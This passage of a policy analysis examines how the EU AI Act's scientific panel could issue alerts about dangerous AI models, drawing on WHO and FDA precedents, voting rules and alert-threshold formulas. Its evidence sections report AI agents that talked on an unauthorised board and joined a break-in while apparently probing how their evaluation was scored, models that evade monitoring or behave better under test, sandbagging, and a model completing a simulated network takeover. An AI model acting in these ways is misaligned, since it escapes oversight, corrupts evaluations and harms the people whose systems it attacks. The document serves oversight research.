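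New flagship models and major updates now come out every few months. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 12 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December. If a panel had become suspicious of GPT-5 the day it was released, the six-week route would have ended on 18 September, well before the next version. The 17-week route would have ended on 4 December, after GPT-5.1 was already in use and a week before GPT-5.2 came out.

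A late alert could still be useful because new versions often keep the abilities of old ones. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also generally treat versions a provider builds on the same large pre-training run as a single model. But the company may have changed the safeguards in the meantime, so the panel would have to repeat its tests.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took roughly two months to publish an assessment of the Hugging Face break-in, on 21 September 2026 (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The panel had no power to demand documents, but it could start from an incident that OpenAI had already confirmed. The EU panel may often have much less to start from.

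When public evidence supports a suspicion, members should usually send the alert and let the AI Office obtain the documents. The office can demand them under its own powers, without 20 authorisations, and the rapporteur and contributors appointed after an alert can help interpret them. Members can also suggest questions informally, as they did for the office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The formal request is better suited to slower work, such as advising on how to classify a group of models.

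For models that only the provider's staff can use, there may be no public evidence at all, so the panel would need company documents before it could write anything. The law is also least certain for these models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, wrote that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. A provider could raise the same doubts to delay a request, so the Commission would help the panel by publishing its own view.

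### The WHO and China in January 2020

The WHO gets most of its information from governments, and it has less power over them than the Commission has over AI companies. Governments must report possible emergencies and answer the WHO's requests for verification, but the WHO cannot fine a government for withholding information or send in inspectors without the government's consent.

A panel can look for information outside the companies it watches. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the Wuhan health authority's website. The WHO asked the Chinese authorities for details the next day and received some on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the new coronavirus by then, but nobody published a genome until 11 January. The Associated Press later reported that WHO officials had complained in private about how little data China was giving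 them, while praising the country in public.

The Emergency Committee first met on 22 January. Its members were almost evenly divided, so Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus asked them to continue the next day. They had figures of 557 cases and 17 deaths in China, and few cases elsewhere. Several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency, and Tedros did not declare one.

When the committee met again on 30 January, China had confirmed 7,711 cases, nearly 14 times as many as at the previous meeting, although some of the increase came from wider testing. The virus had also spread between people in three other countries. The committee now advised that this was an emergency, and Tedros declared one the same day. In 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of the pandemic, concluded that the outbreak had probably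 met the criteria by 22 January.

Missing data may not explain the eight-day delay, because members of the committee looked at the same evidence on 22 January and disagreed. Some of the doubters might have changed their minds if they had seen better records from Wuhan, or they might have wanted to wait anyway. The earlier delay is easier to attribute to China, because the WHO could not assess how easily the virus spread until Chinese officials shared findings from their hospitals and laboratories.

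AI companies could cause the same problem, since they also learn about a danger first and may be embarrassed by it. The Commission's advantage is that it can fine a company for incomplete answers. But it has to know enough to ask the right question, because a company doesn't have to mention an internal test that the questions don't cover unless another duty requires disclosure.

### Rosiglitazone and the trials that nobody had added up

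The FDA can demand much more information than the WHO can. It normally receives each patient's results from the main trials, and its statisticians repeat the analysis. But the drug's maker designs most of those trials, so they may be too small or too short to answer questions the company did not ask.

In 1999, the FDA approved rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, because it lowered blood sugar. In May 2007, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic published an analysis in the New England Journal of Medicine that pooled 42 trials, many of which had never appeared in a journal. They found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher for patients taking rosiglitazone than for those in the comparison groups.

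Nissen and Wolski could do their analysis without GlaxoSmithKline's permission because the company had put summaries of its trials online after New York's attorney general sued it over a different drug. GlaxoSmithKline had also sent the FDA its own pooled analysis in 2006, which suggested a higher heart risk too, but the agency was still reviewing the matter and had not warned the public. So two outsiders started the debate using public summaries, although the FDA had better data and could have started it earlier.

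The outsiders' evidence was also weaker than it first seemed, because it depended on only 158 heart attacks across all the trials, and Nissen and Wolski had no records for individual patients. In July 2007, FDA advisers voted 20 to 3 that the drug increased the risk of heart problems, but 22 to 1 to keep it on the market. The FDA severely restricted it in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after a new review of a large trial found no clear increase in heart attacks.

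A similar register for AI would list every test that a provider ran for dangerous capabilities on a released model, including the tests that found nothing. Outsiders can currently see only what a provider puts in its system card. Providers that have signed the code of practice send fuller reports to the AI Office, but the public gets a summary at most. Some details would have to stay secret because they could help people misuse a model. But panel members could use even a bare list of tests, dates and scores to notice that a worrying test had disappeared from one version to the next, and a rapporteur could use it to decide which documents to ask for.

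### Putting evaluators inside the companies

In November 2026, the European Commission invited proposals for "embedded evaluation", in which qualified outsiders get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Office will hold an online workshop on it in January 2027.

An embedded evaluator could examine a model months before its release and ask the engineers who trained it about an odd result. They might also notice that the company had dropped a test, which is hard to discover from outside. A panel would learn more about unreleased models from this remedy than from any of the others.

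The AI Office has not settled how this arrangement should work. Its questions for the workshop include whether evaluators should see training data, monitoring systems and incident records, and whether they should stay continuously, for a fixed term or at intervals. It also asks what evaluators could publish and on what grounds a provider could delay a report or black out parts of it. It mentions cooling-off periods and rotating individual evaluators as possible safeguards, since people who spend a year working beside a company's staff may come to share their views.

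The most important question for the scientific panel is whether an evaluator could report a danger to the AI Office without the provider's permission. The office's published questions cover publication but do not directly address this. If the provider's lawyers had to approve a report first, the panel might not learn about a danger until after the model's release. The contract should give evaluators the right to contact the office at any time, and the office should pass serious warnings to the panel's chair.

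Someone also has to choose and pay the evaluators. The Commission cites proposals from Apollo Research and the AI Evaluator Forum as examples of what it wants. These organisations know the work well, but they could gain business or influence from the rules they propose. Panel members who work for such organisations should declare this when the panel discusses the subject.

### Checking what providers claim

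The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarised asks the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including those about computation and test results. A rough check on computation is fairly simple. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might use 40% of that. Ten thousand of these chips would then reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days. If a provider said it had stayed below the threshold but had rented that many chips for three months, the AI Office would have good reason to ask how it had used them.

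This method has weaknesses. The share of a chip's capacity that a company uses varies, and the same chips may have trained several models. The office would also need records from the provider or its cloud company to find out how many chips there were. But the method only has to identify the cases that deserve a closer look.

Officials can check test results by repeating some of the tests on the same version of the model. This would catch false or careless reports and discourage others. It would not reveal tests the provider never ran, and the safety unit's 40 or so staff could repeat only a few tests. Panel members could help by choosing which results to check, since they know which tests are easiest to get wrong.

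### Direct access for the panel

A more radical change would let the panel demand information directly from providers. This would cut the total in the estimate above only from 119 days to 98. It would remove the AI Office's two-week review and the week for the Commission to send its demand, but the provider would still need time to reply.

If the panel requested information from companies directly, it would still have to go back to the Commission whenever one refused, because the panel cannot impose fines. Companies would also object to handing secrets to part-time experts, some of whom may later work for a competitor, and would probably go to court.

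The Commission could save more time by letting rapporteurs read the relevant documents that the AI Office already has. That would remove the week for sending a demand and the three weeks for a reply, reducing the total to 91 days. Companies would not have to hand over anything new, and the AI Office could still refuse access where it saw a real security risk. The office could start sharing these documents voluntarily, but an amendment to Article 17 would give panel members a rule to rely on if it became less cooperative.

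## Judging whether the evidence justifies an alert

Members of the EU panel will rarely know that a model is dangerous when they decide whether to warn the AI Office. They may have one worrying test result, or an incident with several possible explanations. Waiting for better evidence could take months, but sending an alert about every odd result would waste a small office's time. The AI Act gives the panel only a few words of guidance on how strong the evidence must be.

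### What "reason to suspect" requires

The Act does not define "reason to suspect" or give it a probability. The phrase presumably requires evidence that would lead an informed outsider to take the danger seriously, even if they thought the model was probably safe.

EU courts have dealt with a similar standard in competition law, where the Commission needs reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement before it inspects a company's offices. When the cable maker Nexans challenged an inspection, the General Court found in 2012 that the Commission had such grounds for high-voltage cables but not for other electric cables, and annulled the part of the decision covering the other cables. An alert is much less intrusive than an inspection, so it should not need stronger evidence. But the case suggests that a panel with evidence only about hacking should not speculate about weapons in its alert.

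The main difference between justifying a suspicion and proving a danger is whether the panel must rule out innocent explanations. If a model solves a difficult hacking exercise, it may have real skill, or its training data may have included the solution. The panel would have to rule out memorisation to prove the danger, but it can justify a suspicion by showing that real skill is a serious possibility. It should still mention memorisation so that the AI Office can check for it.

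The danger ground also requires a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. Springlex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* notes that the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A severe harm can therefore justify an alert at a lower probability than a mild one.

"At Union level" probably excludes problems that one national authority could handle, such as a chatbot that gives wrong advice about a single country's taxes. The phrase does not necessarily require harm in all 27 member states. The systemic risks in the European Commission's *Recital 110* include a chain reaction that could affect an entire city or field of activity.

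### What the computing threshold settles

If panel members have good reason to think that a provider used more than 10^25 operations to train a model, they can rely on the Act's presumption and send an alert on the classification ground without testing the model. To contest the classification, the provider must show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

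Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that computation is the most suitable metric for finding models that deserve further scrutiny, but a compute threshold does not settle whether a model is dangerous.

The threshold also becomes less selective as developers use more computation. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that experts and governments had urged the Commission to update it. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed regular reviews with help from expert groups. The Commission made a review a priority for 2026 but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*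 (LexisNexis, 2026). The threshold was still 10^25 in the Commission's edition of the Act as of 27 July 2026.

For models below the threshold, the panel has to judge capabilities directly. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever those models improve. On a literal reading, a model could be as good at hacking as last year's most advanced models and still not qualify. An alert about such a model should rely on the danger ground.

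*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests making the comparison with benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a statistical technique, principal component analysis, can combine the scores into a weighted total that reflects general ability. Regulators would pick a reference model, and any model that matched its total would count as having high-impact capabilities. A model that did badly on one benchmark would not need to be tested on the rest, which would save effort.

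Hobbhahn and colleagues' worked example used four benchmarks, more than 30 models and OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference. The choice of reference model largely determines the result. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and a regulator that still used it would catch far more models than one that chose a leading model from late 2026. They recommended updating the tests and the threshold every six months. They also proposed measures against "sandbagging", in which a provider deliberately makes its model underperform.

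A model's general ability is a poor guide to its particular dangers. Vanschoren (2025) points out in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that a model may lag behind the leaders in reasoning but still help with cyberattacks. Vanschoren proposes adding benchmarks for specific harms, but says many are still being developed. Tests for cyberattacks are fairly mature, while those for harmful manipulation are at an early stage.

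### Evidence about cyberattacks, biology and loss of control

Cyberattacks are probably the easiest danger to demonstrate, because a tester can see whether a model has broken into a system. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network that took 32 steps to take over fully. It was the first model to complete the attack in the institute's tests, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not tell whether the model could take over a well-protected company's network.

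Despite its weaknesses, this result would support an alert on the danger ground, because it concerns a named model and a specific kind of attack, and many European companies have poorly protected networks. The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarised would add much less. It described Mythos as leading a group of models with dangerous cyberattack capabilities, but the panel would need to see the tests behind that claim.

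Biological evidence is harder to interpret. Testers cannot safely let a novice try to make a dangerous pathogen, so they often use written questions about laboratory work instead. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% on practical problems, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own areas.

In February 2026, the research organisation Active Site published a practical trial with less alarming results. In the trial, 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks similar to those needed to produce a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the others completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the trial was too small to rule out either a modest benefit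 or none.

A panel should therefore not treat a high score on a biology quiz as proof that a model can help an amateur in a laboratory. The second International AI Safety Report calls this kind of problem an "evaluation gap", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. But the trial used models from mid-2025, so it offers only limited reassurance about newer ones. The panel could reasonably send an alert if a current model did well on the written tests and gave novices measurable help with a practical task.

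The best evidence from 2026 on loss of control comes from real incidents. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face break-in in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents (copies of a model working on tasks) had communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In late July, Stan had described the culprit as a single rogue agent, so an alert based on the first news reports could have badly understated the problem.

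An incident like this shows what a model did in one setting, but not how often it would do the same elsewhere. METR found that the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored. The panel could suspect that a released version, with different tools and safeguards, would also have reason to behave this way, but it would need to know what OpenAI had changed since July, which the AI Office has now asked.

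Evidence may become harder to obtain. Uuk also writes that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If testers can no longer follow a model's reasoning, they will have more trouble telling a deliberate escape from a mistake. Models may also behave better when they detect a test.

Benchmarks also have more ordinary faults. The European Commission's *AI benchmarking* (2025) describes a review of about 110 studies that found shortcomings in how researchers design and use them. Two benchmarks with the same fault may both produce wrong results, so the panel should look for different kinds of evidence. A flawed written test and an ambiguous incident can together make a reasonable case for an alert if they point to the same danger.

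### How probable does a danger have to be?

The panel can mistakenly send an alert about a harmless model or fail to send one about a dangerous model.

Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed danger, and p the probability that the model is dangerous, given the evidence. If the panel sends an alert, the expected cost of being wrong is (1 − p) × F. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × M. It should send the alert when silence would cost more:

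p × M > (1 − p) × F

Rearranging this gives:

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, then F = 1 and M = 19, and the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. A member who thinks a model is 90% likely to be safe should still vote for an alert.

The same reasoning shows why most alerts could be false. Nobody knows the true numbers, so these are illustrative. If 20 of 1,000 models (2%) were dangerous, a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would flag 16 dangerous models and 98 harmless ones. A flagged model would then have a 16 in 114 chance of being dangerous, or about 14%.

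This is well above 5%, so the panel should send an alert about each flagged model, even though 86% of the alerts will be false. The total loss would be 174, with 98 from the false alarms and 76 from the four dangerous models that the test missed. The loss would be 380 if the panel never sent an alert and 980 if it sent one about every model.

### Changing the numbers

The table changes one number at a time and keeps the threshold at 5%.

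| Change to the example | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Send an alert? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | Yes |
| 0.5% of models are dangerous, instead of 2% | 4% | No |
| 10% of models are dangerous | 47% | Yes |
| The test catches 40% of dangerous models, instead of 80% | 8% | Yes |
| The test wrongly flags 30% of harmless models, instead of 10% | 5.2% | Yes, just |
| The test wrongly flags 1% of harmless models | 62% | Yes |

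Whether an alert is justified depends most on quantities the panel will find hard to estimate, such as the share of models that are dangerous. With this test, an alert stops being worthwhile if that share is below about one in 150. Researchers have no reliable way to measure the share, particularly for harms that have never happened. But they can measure how often a test wrongly flags harmless models by running it on older models that have been widely used without causing the harm in question.

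Panel members don't need to agree on exactly how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. At a 14% probability of danger, an alert is justified if a missed danger is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm, so members who put the ratio at 10 would agree with members who put it at 100 that the panel should issue the alert.

Repeating a test could help more than arguing about costs. If a flagged model also fails a second, equally accurate test, the probability of danger rises from 14% to about 57%. If it passes, the probability falls to 3.5%, and the panel should not send an alert. This assumes the two tests' errors are independent. The panel also has to consider how much harm could happen during the extra weeks the second test takes.

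M should include only the harm that an alert could prevent. If an alert would prevent only a tenth of the total harm, perhaps because thousands of people have already copied the model's weights, the threshold rises from 5% to 34%. An international expert report found that misuse of such models is harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*.

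A very large M causes a different problem. If a missed danger were 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 0.1%. Since 2% of models in the example are dangerous, the panel would have to send an alert about every model without testing any. The Act prevents this by requiring a concrete and identifiable risk, so members need evidence about a particular model, however terrible the harm they imagine.

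The formula still requires value judgements. Panel members are experts on how likely a danger is, but not on how many false alarms Europe should accept to avoid a disaster. They could agree on a rough ratio with the AI Office before any particular company is involved, which would make it harder for either side to raise or lower the standard to suit a case.

### WHO's criteria and the Ebola decisions

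The WHO has three written criteria for declaring an international public health emergency: an extraordinary event, a danger to other countries and a possible need for a coordinated international response. Its emergency committees have not applied them consistently. In *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020) examined the committees' statements on the nine events they had considered. The committees often interpreted the criteria vaguely and did not explain which ones an event had met. Mullen and colleagues called for standard guidelines and clearer justifications.

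The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018 shows how hard it can be to judge whether the evidence justifies an alert. The World Health Organization's Emergency Committee declined to recommend declaring an emergency in October 2018 and again in April 2019. By its next meeting, on 14 June 2019, there had been 2,108 cases and 1,411 deaths, and the virus had reached Uganda.

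The committee declined again. At the WHO's *Emergency Committee press conference* (2019), acting chair Preben Aavitsland said that the outbreak was an extraordinary event with a risk of international spread. But the committee believed formal WHO recommendations would not improve the response. It had also discussed possible unintended consequences of a declaration.

Keaten and Cheng (2019) reported that some experts thought the Ebola outbreak had met the criteria for an emergency long before. *WHO under pressure over Ebola response* reported that critics also wanted a declaration to spur other countries to act. The WHO was short of money, having received less than half of the $98 million it needed for February to July. Aavitsland replied that declaring an emergency to raise funds would be a misuse of the declaration.

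The criteria include whether the event may require a coordinated international response, and the committee itself was urging other countries to pay for one. Aavitsland was right that the criteria do not mention fundraising, but they also do not mention whether WHO recommendations would improve the response. The committee seems to have judged whether a declaration would be useful instead of whether the outbreak met the criteria.

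In July, doctors confirmed a case in Goma, a city of more than a million people on the Rwandan border. The committee met again on 17 July and this time supported a declaration, which the Director-General made the same day. The emergency lasted until June 2020, according to the WHO's *Ebola Virus Disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*. It is unclear how many lives an earlier declaration would have saved, because a large response was already under way.

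The committee had some reason to doubt that its recommendations would help. Opinio Juris' *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2020) notes that countries had not followed such recommendations in earlier emergencies. But it argues that the WHO later misapplied the criteria to Covid-19 as well.

The EU panel has more freedom to consider whether an alert would be useful, because Article 90 says it "may" send one. But members should judge this separately from whether the evidence meets the legal standard. If they decide against an alert only because the AI Office already knows about the problem, they should record that reason. Otherwise, officials might think the panel had found the model safe.

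The WHO system also has a lower standard for an earlier step, in which a government notifies the WHO of an event without having to show that it is an international emergency. *Global Public Health Security* explains that under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the WHO of an event that meets at least two of four conditions: it seriously affects public health, it is out of the ordinary, it could well spread to other countries, and it could well lead them to restrict travel or trade.

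A qualified alert is more like this notification than like the Director-General's declaration, because the alert and the notification are both ways to tell an authority about something it may need to investigate. EU panel members who copied the caution of a WHO Emergency Committee would be following the wrong part of the WHO system.

### The questions the FDA asks

FDA advisory committees have less freedom to choose their test, because officials write the questions in advance. In December 2020, the FDA asked its vaccine committee whether the benefits of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine outweighed its risks for people aged 16 and over. The members voted 17 to 4 that they did, with one abstention.

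The question named the product, the people who would use it and the comparison to make, but members had to give one answer for both teenagers and adults. Some who voted against were worried about the small amount of data on 16- and 17-year-olds, not about the vaccine's use in adults. A reader who saw only the vote count could easily think that four experts had rejected the vaccine altogether.

The FDA can avoid some of this confusion by splitting a question into parts. In 2007, it asked its advisers two separate questions about the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, so they could acknowledge the heart risk without recommending withdrawal.

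The EU panel could write similar questions for each draft alert. For instance, members could first consider whether a model can find and exploit flaws in hospital software without expert help. They could then consider how likely criminals would be to have access to the same abilities, and whether the AI Office could still reduce the risk. Someone who doubted the test results could then say so without seeming to argue that attacks on hospitals do not matter.

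The panel should accept weaker evidence for an alert than the FDA requires to approve a drug. A new drug stays off the market until its maker provides substantial evidence that it works, usually from controlled trials. If the panel demanded evidence that strong, people could be using an AI model during the years it took to gather the evidence.

### Could false alarms destroy trust?

The strongest practical reason for caution is that officials may stop paying attention to alerts if too many are false. If six out of seven are false, the AI Office might give the next one to a junior official or close it after a quick look. The false alarms would then be partly responsible for the damage if the office ignored a real danger.

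Weather warnings provide some evidence for this effect. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States with different false alarm rates. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

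However, AI Office staff have two weeks to act, can read the panel's reasons and can ask for more information, whereas people who hear a tornado siren have minutes and usually cannot check the evidence. The number of alerts should also be manageable. If the panel tested 50 models a year with the accuracy assumed above, it would send about six alerts, about five of them false.

The formula can show how much trust would have to be lost before an alert stopped being worthwhile. In the example, an alert remains worthwhile until the harm from a false alarm rises from 1 to about 3.1. If one real danger came later, and ignoring it would cause a harm of 19, each false alarm would have to reduce the chance that the office acted on that danger by about 11 percentage points to reach this threshold. That could happen if the panel sent several careless alerts, but it seems unlikely if the alerts are well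 reasoned and the office understands that most will be false.

False alarms can harm providers as well as the AI Office. The preamble to the Implementing Regulation cites an alert's possible implications for the provider to justify the majority requirement (Springlex, 2025). If news of an alert leaked, a company might lose customers or its share price might fall, even if the office closed the alert a week later. This is a good reason to describe uncertainty carefully and to withdraw an alert quickly when new evidence undermines it.

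Critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger of the 2009 influenza pandemic, which turned out to be milder than many had feared. Five years later, others accused it of waiting too long to declare an emergency over the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which killed more than 11,000 people. The earlier criticism may have contributed to the delay by making officials more cautious, but there were other reasons too.

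Early warnings do not always lead to early action. Clift (2020), in *Coronavirus*, asked whether an earlier emergency declaration over Covid-19 could have changed the course of events. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response later found that many countries waited through February 2020 to see what would happen, after the WHO had already declared an emergency. The benefits of an early AI alert therefore depend partly on whether the AI Office has enough staff to respond.

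For the EU panel, late alerts still seem more dangerous than mistaken ones, because a mistaken alert is fairly easy to correct. The panel could protect its reputation by including an estimated probability in each alert. If it wrote that a model had about a one in seven chance of being dangerous, and six out of seven such models proved harmless, the AI Office would have no reason to trust the panel less.

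## Voting on an alert

An alert needs 31 votes. Article 18(1) of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation requires "at least a simple majority of the members of the scientific panel", which has 60 members. The 2024 draft required a qualified majority, which the Future of Life Institute warned could lead to deadlock and long deliberations.

The voting threshold is based on the panel's total membership, so abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting no. If 45 members attended a meeting and voted 30 to 15 for an alert, the alert would fail. Members probably cannot send a proxy, since Article 10 forbids them to delegate their responsibilities.

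Empty seats, however, can lower the number of votes needed. If two members resigned and the Commission had not yet replaced them, the panel would have 58 members and 30 votes would be enough.

### The missing rules of procedure

The panel must adopt rules of procedure that cover voting, and the secretariat must publish them "without undue delay". The European Commission's web page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, showed none. The Commission's account of the panel's meeting on 23 November does not mention the adoption of rules or a vote on any alert. The AI Act's other advisory bodies seem further ahead. Uuk reports that the Advisory Forum adopted its rules on 16 November and that the AI Board endorsed a new version of its own two days later.

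It is not publicly known how the panel would handle absence, recusal or an urgent vote. The Regulation does not set a quorum, but an alert needs 31 votes, so a small meeting could block one but not issue one. If only 25 members attended in August, a draft alert would fail even if all of them supported it. The rules should then let the members who drafted it put it to a written vote of the whole panel.

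The Regulation expressly allows a silence procedure, in which the organiser circulates a document with a deadline and treats no reply as consent. The European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024) included one in its original rules, which gave members at least five working days to vote in writing. A majority of all members could stop the procedure and have the Board discuss the question at a meeting instead.

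A silence procedure would be risky for an alert. Suppose 12 panel members replied in favour, 10 objected and 38 did not answer. If silence counted as agreement, the alert would pass by 50 to 10. Otherwise, it would be 19 votes short of a majority. A provider that later challenged a fine could argue that a majority had never made the "decision" that Article 18 requires. The Commission could answer that Article 8 allows silence procedures and makes no exception for alerts, and it is hard to say who would win.

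The panel would do better to reserve silence procedures for minutes and work plans and to require an express vote on alerts. Article 11 already obliges members to answer the chair and the secretariat, so the chair can follow up with members who have not voted.

### When members step aside

Suppose eight members must recuse themselves because of ties to a provider. If they still count toward the total of 60, the alert needs 31 of the remaining 52 votes, or about 60%. If they don't count, it needs only 27.

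| Members who step aside | Members left to vote | Votes needed if the total stays at 60 | Votes needed if they leave the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 31 (52%) | 31 |
| 8 | 52 | 31 (60%) | 27 |
| 15 | 45 | 31 (69%) | 23 |
| 20 | 40 | 31 (78%) | 21 |
| 30 | 30 | Impossible | 16 |

The Regulation's voting rule does not mention recusal, but its wording favours keeping the total at 60, because someone who sits out one vote is still a member of the panel. The EU's treaties use "simple majority" in the same way for the Council, where national ministers meet, to mean a majority of all the Council's members. For most votes in the European Parliament, they instead require a majority of the votes cast.

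The panel could try to adopt the lower number in its rules of procedure, since Article 18 lets it add "more specific procedures". However, the words "at least" suggest that the panel can only make the requirement stricter. Until the Commission or a court says otherwise, the safe course is to collect 31 votes.

Recusal is supposed to remove a conflicted member's influence from a decision, but here it works as a vote against the alert. A member who wanted to protect a company could do so as effectively by recusing themselves as by voting no. The problem would be worst for alerts about the largest AI companies, which fund and employ the most researchers. In principle, a company could make alerts about its models harder to pass by giving small grants to many panel members' laboratories.

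If many members were recused, removing them from the total would create the opposite problem. With 30 recusals, 16 people could issue an alert in the name of a panel of 60. An amendment to Article 18 could require a majority of the members entitled to vote and at least, say, 20 votes in favour. An alert would then need 27 votes with eight recusals and 20 votes with 30 recusals.

### How WHO and FDA committees settle disagreements

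A WHO Emergency Committee tries to reach a common view. The WHO's general rules for expert committees say that members should not vote on scientific questions, and they let dissenting members have their opinions recorded. When a committee can't agree, the WHO reports the division. In July 2022, the committee on mpox (then called monkeypox) failed to reach a consensus, and the WHO published the arguments on each side. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency anyway and told reporters that nine members had been against it and six in favour.

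Members of FDA advisory committees all vote at the same time. An official then reads each member's name and vote into the record, and the members explain their votes in turn. These explanations can matter more than the count, as with the advisers who voted against the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine only because of the limited data on teenagers.

A yes-or-no vote can also hide doubt, because a hesitant yes counts as much as a certain one. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* examined transcripts of the FDA's cancer drug committee from January 2008 to October 2022, looking for members who said they had struggled to decide or who expressed reluctance or hesitation about their vote.

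The EU panel cannot rely on consensus alone, because the Regulation requires a majority, but it can still ask members to explain their votes. A record showing that 35 members supported an alert, and that most of them relied on the same hacking test, would help the AI Office more than the vote count alone.

### Do members copy earlier votes?

Until 2007, FDA advisers usually voted in sequence around the table, so later voters knew how earlier ones had voted. The FDA then moved to simultaneous voting because of concerns about herding, in which people follow earlier voters against their own judgement. Votes were unanimous on about 45% of questions under the old procedure and 26% under the new one.

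That drop suggests copying but doesn't show how much occurred, because advisers who have read the same trial results will often agree without influencing each other. To separate these explanations, Newham and Midjord (2018), in *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees*, collected more than ten thousand votes cast either sequentially or simultaneously. The simultaneous votes show how often members agree when they can't see anyone else's vote, which gives a baseline for the sequential ones.

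The statistical model in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* assumes two types of member. An "expressive" member votes yes if their own reading of the evidence is favourable enough. A "herd" member also considers the votes so far, so after several yes votes they will vote yes on weaker evidence. The paper's poster describes two versions of the herd member. One properly allows for the possibility that earlier voters were copying too, while the other naively treats each earlier vote as an independent opinion.

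In the May 2020 version of the paper, Newham and Midjord estimated that around half of the advisers were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes went the other way. On average, 9% of sequential votes were herd votes. This share is much lower because a willing adviser changes their vote only when the earlier votes contradict their own view and are strong enough to outweigh it. On a committee of 12, 9% is about one vote per question, enough to decide only a close vote.

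These figures depend on the model, since nobody can observe what an adviser privately thought. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules around the time it changed the voting procedure, so the committees may have changed in other ways. But the drop in unanimity and the estimates both suggest that votes reflect advisers' private views more accurately when they are cast simultaneously.

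One argument for sequential voting is that later jurors have more information, as *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries* (2020) notes. The paper also cites research on online recommendation systems in which sequential voting surfaced better content than independent voting. On a question about viruses, a computer security expert might sensibly follow the votes of three virologists. But the virologists can share what they know in the discussion, and the security expert can then vote without seeing their ballots.

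Discussion can still influence members who vote simultaneously. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* analysed non-unanimous approval votes by an FDA panel on heart and circulation devices from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats meant they spoke later were more likely to be in the minority, even when the panel voted simultaneously. Early speakers may have shaped the majority's opinion, though the pattern does not prove this. The EU panel could vary the speaking order and ask members for a private probability estimate before anyone speaks.

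Copying also makes a large majority seem like stronger evidence than it is. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (2026), a study of public votes in online communities, found that later voters tended to defer to earlier opinion instead of scrutinizing the choice themselves, particularly if they were on the edge of the community's network. The communities' choices still turned out well, at least on the outcomes the study could observe. So a vote of 50 to 10 might be correct even if only a few of the 50 had checked the evidence.

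### Sixty readers of the same tests

Suppose each of the panel's 60 members had a 60% chance of being right and their mistakes were unrelated. Under the 31-vote rule, the panel would be right more than 90% of the time, because half or more of the members would rarely be wrong at once.

Panel members will often read the same few evaluations, perhaps one system card and two outside tests. If a model had memorised the answers to a hacking test, everyone who relied on its score would overestimate its hacking ability. Secret and simultaneous voting would not prevent this, because it only stops members from copying each other.

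A standard formula shows how much this matters. Let n be the number of members and ρ the correlation between their errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that everybody makes the same one. If the panel averages its members' probability estimates, the average is as reliable as that of this many independent people:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

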